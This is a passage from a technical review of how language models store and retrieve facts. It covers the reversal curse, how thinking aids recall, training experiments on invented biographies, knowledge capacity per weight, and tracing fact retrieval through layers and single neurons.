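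That view may have been right about the models of 2022. Gemma 3 4B, which is about as large as some of the GPT-Neo models in the PopQA test, encoded only 43% of the facts in the WikiProfile benchmark, and the gap in encoding between rare and popular facts was much wider in small models than in larger ones. The PopQA questions also cover subjects that may be more obscure than the rare Wikipedia pages in the WikiProfile sample, so the two tests may not cover equally rare facts.

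#### Reversed questions and multiple choice

The objection does not apply to the comparison between directions, because each direction has two questions and the model has to pass both. All the models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reversed questions. The difference persisted when the researchers included facts that were not encoded and when they compared answers of the same type, such as people or places. GPT-5's gap of 9 points is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found with invented facts. Wikipedia facts probably also appear in the opposite order elsewhere in the training text.

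The disadvantage on reversed questions disappeared in multiple-choice form. Nine of the 13 models did better on them than on the direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Random guessing can't explain this, since a model that guessed would rarely pick the right one of four shuffled options in most of eight attempts. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to produce the answer.

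The multiple-choice results show that the models have stored something relevant, but not necessarily in both directions. When "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can go from the band to its bassist, the direction it learned, and match that name with the one in the question. It could therefore pass this test and still be unable to go from the bassist to the band. Wrong options can also be easy to rule out. For this fact, one of them was "Friends Again", which the question itself names as the members' former band.

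In current models, the reversal curse is a failure to recall a fact that they store in some form. It is still unclear whether the weights contain a usable link in the reverse direction, but the way thinking helps gives some indication.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

When GPT-5 could think before answering, its recall rose by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. These comparisons use the same questions and scoring rule with and without thinking, so the improvement is real. But the scoring rule magnifies it. For example, raising the chance of passing each question from 90% to 95% would raise the share of facts counted as known from 66% to 81%.

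Thinking obviously helps with problems that have several steps, but it is less obvious why it would help a model recall where a band played its first concert, which takes only one. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking may make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. It may let the model infer the answer from other facts, or it may help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

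Models trained to think became more consistently right, whereas greater variety would have made them less consistent. The Gemma models, which were only told to reason step by step, did become less consistent. In the models trained to think, thinking also recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most about 20% of those that were not encoded. The researchers therefore favour retrieval as the explanation.

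The second comparison is weaker than it looks. If a model failed only one of four recall questions about a fact, the fact is easy to recover, since thinking has to correct just that one answer. These near misses are probably more common among encoded facts. A fact that a model couldn't produce even when given the passage is likely to be harder in every respect.

Gekhman and colleagues tested more directly what the thinking text contributes. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off, so the weights are the same in both conditions. They took up to 100 answers to each question and checked whether any was right. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Thinking therefore brought out answers that the models almost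 never gave without it, even in many attempts. Questions that needed several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

Thinking may help only because it gives the model more computation before it answers, regardless of the content. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set of 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the gain didn't come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

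The other possibility is that the thinking contains useful facts. The researchers extracted the facts Gemini had written, removed any that directly gave the answer, and supplied the rest in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking, measured over many attempts, and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. For example, Gemini without thinking gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its own list of the earlier kings.

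Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming and credit it with most of the benefit. With ordinary thinking, Gemini scored 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets when giving a single answer. These figures come from a separate analysis, but if they are comparable with the others, meaningless filler produced roughly 75 to 85% of the single-answer improvement, more than the researchers' explanation suggests. The fact lists may also have helped unintentionally by including the right name, because the researchers removed statements that tied the answer to the question but kept other mentions of it.

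Both mechanisms suggest that the model had stored some of the facts it failed to recall. Repeating "Let me think." adds no information, so an answer that appears reliably only after the repetition must come from the weights. This is cleaner evidence of stored facts that the model fails to recall than the comparison of encoding and recall rates, because the question, the model and the scoring stay the same. But the 5.6-point improvement on SimpleQA Verified is far smaller than the share of answers that remain wrong, and for most of those the experiment can't show whether the fact is stored.

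The facts a model writes in its thinking can also be wrong. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash itself check each one separately, this time with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the answers were right when every checked fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question. A false fact may still be a sign that an attempt is going badly rather than the reason it fails.

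Selecting only attempts with true facts would have raised Gemini's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But a system that can search the web to check the supporting facts could usually search for the answer instead. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using the checks during training, to reward a model when its thinking contains true facts.

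## Training experiments on how facts get into the weights

When a trained model fails to produce a fact, outsiders rarely know whether its training text contained that fact, how often, or in what words. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model on them from scratch. If they then change only the training text and the model's answers change too, they know that the text caused the difference.

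### One wording or several

In part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They drew these details at random, except that the employer determined the city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

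The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on all the biographies. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had seen no questions about these people, so it could answer only by using what it had learned from their biographies.

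When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Even 9.7% overstates its recall, because birth dates, which always came straight after the name, reached 33%, and a model could get 13.7% on the city of work by always answering New York. Training a model with 682 million weights for longer didn't solve the problem.

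More varied biographies did:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Because all five versions contain the same facts, the first is a clear case of a model encoding facts it can't recall, and the comparison shows that the form of the training text causes the failure. Changing the order helped recall more than changing the words.

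### Where a fact becomes readable

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's last layer just before each of the six facts in a biography. When the training data had one biography per person, with the facts in a fixed order, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the position immediately before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. When the data had five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

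In a fixed-order biography, the birth date, birth city, university and major always come before the employer. The model can learn to predict Meta from this combination without linking Meta to Anya. A question that gives only her name then lacks the cue the model learned. If the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model can predict it only from the name.

This also affects how to interpret the WikiProfile results. A model may use other details in a Wikipedia passage to complete it, so it may have stored the fact without the link from the subject to the fact that it needs to answer a direct question.

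A second kind of probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy correlated with the model's accuracy on questions, as the explanation predicts. These probes were not purely linear, because they could also slightly adjust the token embeddings. They read only the last layer, so an earlier layer may have held a fact they missed. The evidence about training text is stronger because it doesn't depend on the probes.

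Mixing questions into the original training also worked, even without varied wording. When the researchers included the questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the others, even though each person still had only one biography. But questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary training text.

Training on biographies of other people can also help a model answer questions about a person. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and used only the celebrities in the fine-tuning questions. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not help, so the model seems to need examples of a similar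 form.

A commercial model's training text contains many well-documented people and many questions with answers. A fact that appears in only one wording may therefore be much easier to recall than the 9.7% suggests. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a later study by Jiang and colleagues that confirmed their results in Llama 7B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. Still, experiments with invented people can't show what share of the recall failures in GPT-5 or Gemini occur because a fact appeared in only one wording.

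### Using a fact without writing it down

A model may recall a fact and still be unable to use it. In part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) took a model that had been trained on the varied biographies and could recall nearly all birth dates and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned it on questions that required one step beyond recall. Some of these questions used an invented "luckiness" rank for each of the 100 majors. The table shows the results after training on questions about 50,000 people. In the last column, the model had to write the relevant fact before its answer, such as "October" before "yes".

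| Question | Guessing | Immediate answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even-numbered month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than another? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is this person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How far apart are the two majors in rank? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The first result is less impressive than it looks, because the model had only 12 months to sort into odd and even, and its accuracy was still just 75.9% after training on 10,000 people. When ranking majors, it did barely better than guessing after 2.5 million training examples. Practice with written facts also helped little when the model later had to answer immediately.

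The extra step alone is not difficult. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when the prompt contained two small numbers, GPT-4 could say whether their sum was even without writing the sum. Retrieving a fact and using it within the same run of the model seems to be the difficult part. If retrieval finishes in a late layer, few layers remain for the comparison. Once the model has written "Communications", the next run can use that word from its first layer. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

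The same limitation can affect parts of a fact. The biographies always gave dates in the order month, day, year. A model could sometimes give a full birth date correctly but fail when asked for the year alone, because it had learned to produce the year after the month and day.

Writing intermediate steps did not generally solve the reversal curse. Even when a question gave all six facts about a person, the model almost never produced the person's first name, unless the training biographies had put some facts before the name. Writing a fact first helps with a comparison because the question contains the name, which the model can use to retrieve the fact. In a reversed question, the model has to find the name from the facts, and training on text that always starts with the name doesn't teach it to do that.

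Writing out an intermediate step can help if it gives the model another way to reach the fact. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one and then retrieving the verse with that number. This works because numbers appear both before and after verses in its training text. *Pride and Prejudice* has no such numbers, and GPT-4 gave the preceding sentence correctly 0.8% of the time, compared with 65.9% for the following sentence.

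Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that these limitations are inherent in language models that predict text from left to right is too strong as a prediction about current products. They tested GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, and Calderon and colleagues later found that thinking nearly removed GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions.

### How many facts fit

Invented facts also make it possible to measure how much a model can store. Choosing one of S equally likely answers takes log₂ S bits of information. In part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), the measure of what a model has learned about such a fact amounts to

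bits learned = log₂ S + log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A birth month has 12 possible values. A model that is certain of the right month has learned 3.6 bits, one that gives it a probability of 50% has learned 2.6 bits, and one that gives it 1/12 has learned nothing. Each invented person had about 47.6 bits of facts, not counting the name.

The researchers trained models of 1 million to 500 million weights on facts about up to 10 million people. The models could store about 2 bits per weight if each fact appeared in training 1,000 times in different words, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Reducing the precision of each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference, but reducing it to 4 bits lowered capacity to 0.7 bits per weight.

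At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. A birth date within a known century is one of about 36,500 days, so storing it takes about 15 bits, or roughly 8 weights.

It is much less clear how many real facts this would cover. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, but their estimate depends on their belief that those 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a far less favourable estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data.

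Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *How much do language models memorize?* and found a higher capacity. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), so a sequence contains 704. The researchers calculated how many of these bits they could save by using the trained model to compress the sequence. As they added more training sequences, the total saved stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight.

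This figure covers everything a model retains about arbitrary strings, whether or not it could use the information to answer questions. The 2-bit figure covers only names and facts in English sentences, and models could also use most of that knowledge to answer questions. The two figures are better understood as capacities for different kinds of content, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes the higher estimate as a refinement of the lower one.

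Neither number is a fixed property of transformers. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per weight for another family of small transformers, in a random-label experiment modelled on that of Morris and colleagues. All these measurements also depend on how well training uses the weights, so a model might be able to hold more than it learned.

How much a model has stored is harder to measure with natural text because its contents are related. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, the models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then began to rely more on general patterns. With a large enough deduplicated training set, models could complete passages they had been trained on about as often as passages they had never seen. A model may also infer a real fact from others instead of storing it separately. Nearly all facts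 in the invented biographies are independent, which rules out such inference and makes the counting exact, but leaves open how many connected facts a model can hold.

A model can also lack a fact it has plenty of room for, because the rest of its training text made the fact harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with training text that was one eighth useful biographies. The other seven eighths described so many people that the model could learn almost nothing about them. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the extra text cut the amount the model stored from the useful biographies by a factor of 20. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

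### Why eight weights don't hold a birthday

The figure of 8 weights for a birth date is an average, calculated by dividing the total information by the total number of weights. It doesn't mean a researcher could find 8 weights that encode only Anya's birthday.

Attention layers can store facts too. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models without any MLPs, the models reached almost the same capacity if each fact appeared 1,000 times. With 100 appearances, capacity without MLPs was lower by a factor of more than 1.5. In another test, when they removed the last layer of a model near its capacity, the model often lost a far larger share of its knowledge than that layer's share of the weights. They infer that facts are spread across layers. But removing a layer can also prevent a model from retrieving facts stored in other layers, so this is weak evidence about where facts are stored.

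Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, give a mathematical account of how facts can share weights. Each fact links a key vector, such as one for a person, to a value vector, such as one for a city. Multiplying the value by the key produces a small matrix for that fact, and adding these matrices produces a single matrix W:

W = value₁·key₁ᵀ + value₂·key₂ᵀ + …

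Multiplying W by a person's key then gives that person's value plus some of everyone else's, in proportion to how much the keys overlap.

An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose Anna was born in Paris and Ben in Rome. Anna's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0.6, 0.8), while Paris has the value (1, 0) and Rome (0, 1). The two keys overlap by 0.6, so Anna's key gives Paris a score of 1 and Rome a score of 0.6, and the answer is right. Now add Cara, who was also born in Rome and has the key (0.8, 0.6). Her key overlaps with Anna's by 0.8, which raises Rome's score for Anna to 1.4. The matrix now gives the wrong city for Anna, although nobody has changed the fact about her.

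The final matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (1.4, 1.4). Each 1.4 is the sum of contributions from Ben and Cara. Knowledge editing adds another contribution of this kind to a trained matrix.

If no keys overlapped, a matrix with d rows and d columns could hold only d facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random, slightly overlapping vectors, it can hold close to d² facts, reduced by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of facts. This is possible because the many small overlaps, some positive and some negative, largely cancel. With N facts, the interference in any one answer's score is typically about √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1.

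For d = 4,096 and 100,000 facts, the typical interference is 0.08. By a rough calculation, the highest of the 100,000 wrong scores would be only about 0.3, so the matrix would still give the right answer. With a million facts, the typical interference is 0.24 and the highest wrong score would be about 1.2, which is higher than the right one. Without overlap, the same matrix could hold only 4,096 facts.

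This result for a single matrix assumes that every key has a different answer. Birthplaces don't meet that condition, and in the example Rome scored high partly because two people were born there. Nichani and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer can store a complete set of facts in either its attention weights or its MLP, if one of them is large enough. This agrees with the capacity of the models without MLPs. The proofs show that such storage is possible, but not that a large language model trained on ordinary text stores its facts this way.

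### How learning proceeds and what new facts disturb

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the learning of invented biographies step by step in a model with 44 million weights, not counting embeddings. They tested it on wordings it had not seen for each person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. They found three phases:

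1. The model quickly learns what kinds of answer are likely, for instance which cities occur as birthplaces.
2. Its performance then stays level for a long time. It gives plausible cities but does not know who was born where.
3. Finally, it learns the facts about individual people.

The length of the level phase grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be because the model has to be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the facts belong to that person. Zucchet and colleagues propose that the model also has to learn first to direct attention to the name when it predicts a fact.

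To test this, they trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model at a later stage of training. When the patterns came from after the level phase, the new model had no level phase. It received no additional biographies, so seeing each person often enough can't be the whole explanation. In terms of the associative account, the model needs to bring the right key to the stored facts before it can learn them efficiently.

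The level phase was also shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. If attention patterns learned from frequent examples also work for rare ones, this may help explain why including celebrities in the training data improved recall of other people in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. But unequal frequencies slow the later learning of rare facts. Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by changing the balance during training.

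As the model learned facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people it had never encountered. Training it on new people then quickly damaged the facts already stored in its MLPs. The example of Anna and Cara shows how this can happen even if the new facts don't contradict the old ones. Later training may therefore cause a model to fail to recall a fact that earlier training had stored well.

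Gekhman, Yona and colleagues examine the same risk in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) includes a mathematical law for the forgetting involved. The rate of damage in Zucchet's experiments probably doesn't apply to commercial models, which have far more weights and can train on old and new material together.

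## Tracing where a known fact is retrieved in the network

A fact may not be stored in one place in a model's weights, but the model still has to retrieve it at some point between the prompt and the answer. Researchers look for that point by taking a fact that a trained model states correctly and tracing it through the layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should continue with "German".

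In the usual account, which comes mostly from studies of GPT-2 and similar models, early layers combine the tokens of Merkel's name into one vector, and MLPs add facts about her to it. Attention then carries the requested fact to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

### Putting the name together

"Angela" alone doesn't identify Merkel, because many people share that first name. Since attention can't use later tokens, the whole name first becomes available at its last token. *Fact Finding* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tried to reverse-engineer recall down to single neurons. Hochman and colleagues credit it with finding that early attention layers gather the name's earlier tokens at that last token.

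In this prompt, "mother tongue" comes before the name, so the vector at "Merkel" can also depend on which fact is requested. In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the name comes first, so whatever the model adds there can't depend on the question and has to serve any question about her.

### How MLPs could hold facts

An MLP has thousands of neurons. Each neuron has one list of weights that detects a pattern in the vector at a position, and another list that it adds to the residual stream in proportion to how strongly the pattern is present. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call these lists keys and values. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every neuron's passages. In the lower layers,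 a neuron's passages often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

Few of these text patterns amount to facts. Even in the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value favoured most matched the token that followed its strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, although chance would give 0.0004%. An MLP also adds up the outputs of hundreds of active neurons at each position, and in at least 68% of cases the sum favoured a token that none of the individual neurons favoured. The study therefore shows how an MLP could link "Merkel" to "German", but it doesn't show that any single neuron makes that link.

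In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues searched models that fill in missing words for neurons specific to a single fact. Their method used different wordings of the same fact, as Yona, Barzilay and colleagues explain in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). A knowledge neuron for Merkel's mother tongue would be active for "Merkel's native language is" as well as for the original prompt.

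### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the name and then repairs one vector at a time. For the Merkel prompt, with invented probabilities, it works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on the normal prompt and save all its internal vectors. "German" has a probability of 60%.
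2. They run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Angela Merkel". The probability of "German" falls to 10%.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If "German" rises to 35%, that vector has an indirect effect of 25 percentage points, half of what the noise took away.

Meng and colleagues repeated the third step for every position and layer, using 1,000 factual statements and GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to write the answer there. Restoring only the MLP output at the last token of the name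 recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

The vector at layer 15 contains everything that the earlier layers added, so a large effect there doesn't show that layer 15 supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored a vector while fixing the later MLP outputs at that position to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of it. Fixing the attention outputs to their noisy values didn't cause a similar loss. This is good evidence that MLPs in the middle layers contribute something the answer depends on.

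Meng and colleagues suggest that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact. Tracing can't establish this, and the layers it identifies are often not the best ones to edit.

### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines what the vector at the name contains and how the model extracts the answer from it. TheSTUDY used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, all of which the models completed correctly.

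One study applied the logit lens at the last token of a person's or thing's name and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. It then measured what share of them, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about that person or thing. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the average embedding of the name's tokens it was only 4.1% for GPT-2 and 11.5% for GPT-J, so the layers must have added most of this information. Setting ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at this position in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

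The measure picks up associations as well as facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the high-scoring tokens included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". A vector at "Merkel" that favours "German" might also favour many words that merely occur near her name.

Geva and colleagues tested at which layers information moves from the name to the last position by stopping the last position from attending to the name's tokens over several consecutive layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45%, but in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the information that the prompt is about a mother tongue before it receives information about Merkel.

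Attention also selects the answer. In 68.2% of the prompts, the model's final answer ranked first among all tokens in the attention output of at least one layer of GPT-2. In the vector at the name, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average at the same point. So "German" would be one of many words available at "Merkel", and attention would move it to the top. MLPs at the last position can also do this, and produced the answer in 31.3% of the prompts.

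Some attention heads also appear to store facts themselves. When attention produced the answer, at least one head's weights linked one of the name's tokens to that answer in 30.2% of cases for GPT-2 and 39.3% for GPT-J. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without MLPs can still store many facts. The test is only approximate, because the researchers applied the heads' weights to raw embeddings instead of the vectors the heads actually receive.

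Two other studies suggest simple forms for this last step. According to Hochman and colleagues, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2023) shows that for many relations, a roughly linear formula turns the vector at the name into the answer:

answer vector ≈ M·(vector at the name) + b

The matrix M and the offset b depend only on the relation, so the same M and b would give German for Merkel and English for Bill Gates. Like a successful probe, such a formula doesn't show that the model itself computes the answer this way.

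Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda's *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) proposes that models recall a fact by adding up the contributions of several components. As an invented example, suppose a model is asked for Merkel's mother tongue. Some components respond to "Merkel" and together add two points to each of "German", "Berlin" and "chancellor". Others respond to "mother tongue" and together add two points to each of "German", "French" and "Polish". "German" ends with four points and every other token with at most two, which makes "German" at least seven times as probable as any other token. No single component retrieves the fact that Merkel's mother tongue is German.

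### Single neurons for single entities

Yona and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to one entity (a particular person, place, organisation or work). They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They tested seven models on 200 popular entities from PopQA. Merkel isn't among them, but Barack Obama is. They put each name into phrases such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama", and recorded how active every MLP neuron was at the last token of the name, relative to its activity on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

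score = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

which favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest-scoring neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. For Obama it was neuron 10,941 in layer 2. Most misspellings of his name led to the same neuron, and the neuron for Paris was the same in several scripts, so these neurons don't depend on one exact sequence of tokens.

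The researchers report using only two prompts per entity, which makes the score fragile. A weak neuron with activations of 3.00 and 3.01 would score over 1,000, while a stronger one with activations of 9 and 11 would score at most 100. The main evidence that these neurons matter therefore comes from two interventions.

In the ablation test, Yona and colleagues multiplied a neuron's activation by negative numbers down to −3. On a scale where 1 means normal recall, Qwen2.5-7B's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, recall of the matching entity fell substantially without the model breaking down. Yona and colleagues say this shows the neurons are necessary, but multiplying by −3 adds a strong signal in the opposite direction, which could disrupt recall even if the neuron isn't needed for it. Setting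 the activation to zero would be a better test of necessity.

In the other intervention, the researchers tried to restore facts without the name. In a question such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they replaced the vector at "X" with an average over many entities and then activated Obama's neuron. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. By this standard, the model answered 109 questions correctly when the name was present. Activating the right neuron restored 63.3% of these answers. The average vector alone restored 1.8%, as did activating another entity's neuron.

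The difference is large, but 63.3% probably overestimates how often one neuron is enough. The researchers chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, and the strongest was 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average. The result also leaves out entities whose neurons failed the ablation test.

Other models gave weaker results:

| Model | Entities that passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Of these, facts restored by activation |
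|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so chat training made little difference. Qwen3-8B also had early candidates for every entity, but their effects were weaker.

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, some neurons correspond to more than one entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. These neurons may respond to the word that the names have in common, but the results for misspellings and different scripts show that this can't be the whole explanation.

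### Several layers and a second route

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need at the name's position to produce the answer. They studied each model on 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly.

They began by finding the layer after which the name needs no more processing. They copied the vector at "Merkel" from one layer into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". In their illustration, this worked from layer 9 onwards. On average, it worked from layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

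Next they looked for earlier layers the model could skip. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and used his vectors in the layers they wanted to skip. In the illustration, the model wrongly answers "English" if Merkel's embedding goes straight to layer 5, but sending it to layer 4 works. From there the vector can go straight to layer 8, so layers 4 and 8 are enough to get from Merkel's name to "German".

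Most facts needed more layers than this. The paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step. Retrieving a fact therefore usually takes several layers, which goes against the idea that a single MLP looks it up.

The term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes the process in Qwen much better than in Llama. 33.1% of Llama's paths skipped a layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's, and Llama's paths skipped 0.7 layers on average. Counting layer 0, the average Llama path used about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to the point where the name needed no more processing.

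When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a different workable path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended around layers 14 and 18, respectively. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path also worked with the later part of the other.

A second path shows that later layers can retrieve the fact when the earlier ones don't. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show the model ever uses the later layers this way in a normal run. It also doesn't show that the weights contain two separate copies of the fact, since the two paths may share layers. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with earlier vectors for Merkel instead of vectors for Gates, the alternative paths ended even later, around layers 18 and 21. The main paths hardly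 changed, so the results for them are more reliable.

In another test, they gave the later layers the completed vector for Merkel but replaced all her earlier vectors with those for Gates. The answer was wrong for 44.5% of the facts in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In these cases, other positions in the prompt must also have used attention to get information about Merkel from earlier layers, before her vector was complete.

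### Whether both results can hold

Yona and colleagues suggest that entity cells identify the entity and other parts of the network then supply the facts about it, so a neuron that identifies Obama wouldn't need to contain his spouse's name. Their activation test fits this explanation because they changed a neuron in an early layer and left all later layers running normally. Those layers could have retrieved the answer once they received Obama's identity. Similarly, Merkel's neuron would identify her, and several later layers would retrieve the fact that her mother tongue is German.

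The second routes are harder to reconcile with this account. If a path can skip the layer that contains Merkel's neuron and still produce "German", the model doesn't strictly need that neuron. Both results could still be right, because skipping a neuron removes its signal, whereas multiplying its activation by −3 sends a false one. Setting an entity cell to zero and checking whether the later layers recover the answer would test this, but neither study did so.

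Hochman and colleagues also tested whether the vectors along a path identify the entity. They inserted each vector into a new prompt containing descriptions such as "Syria is a country in the Middle East", and checked whether the model wrote the entity's full name. It did so for at least one vector on only 12.9% of the main paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. These low rates are weak evidence against entity cells and against the idea that recall always begins by identifying the entity, because a vector could distinguish Merkel from everyone else without leading the model to write her name in an unfamiliar prompt.

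The larger difficulty is that the two results come from different models. The best evidence for entity cells is from Qwen2.5-7B, which Hochman and colleagues didn't study. Both groups studied versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5 of the 200 entities passed both of Yona's tests in that model. The combined explanation is plausible for Qwen2.5-7B, but nobody has yet shown both parts in the same model.

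### Differences between models

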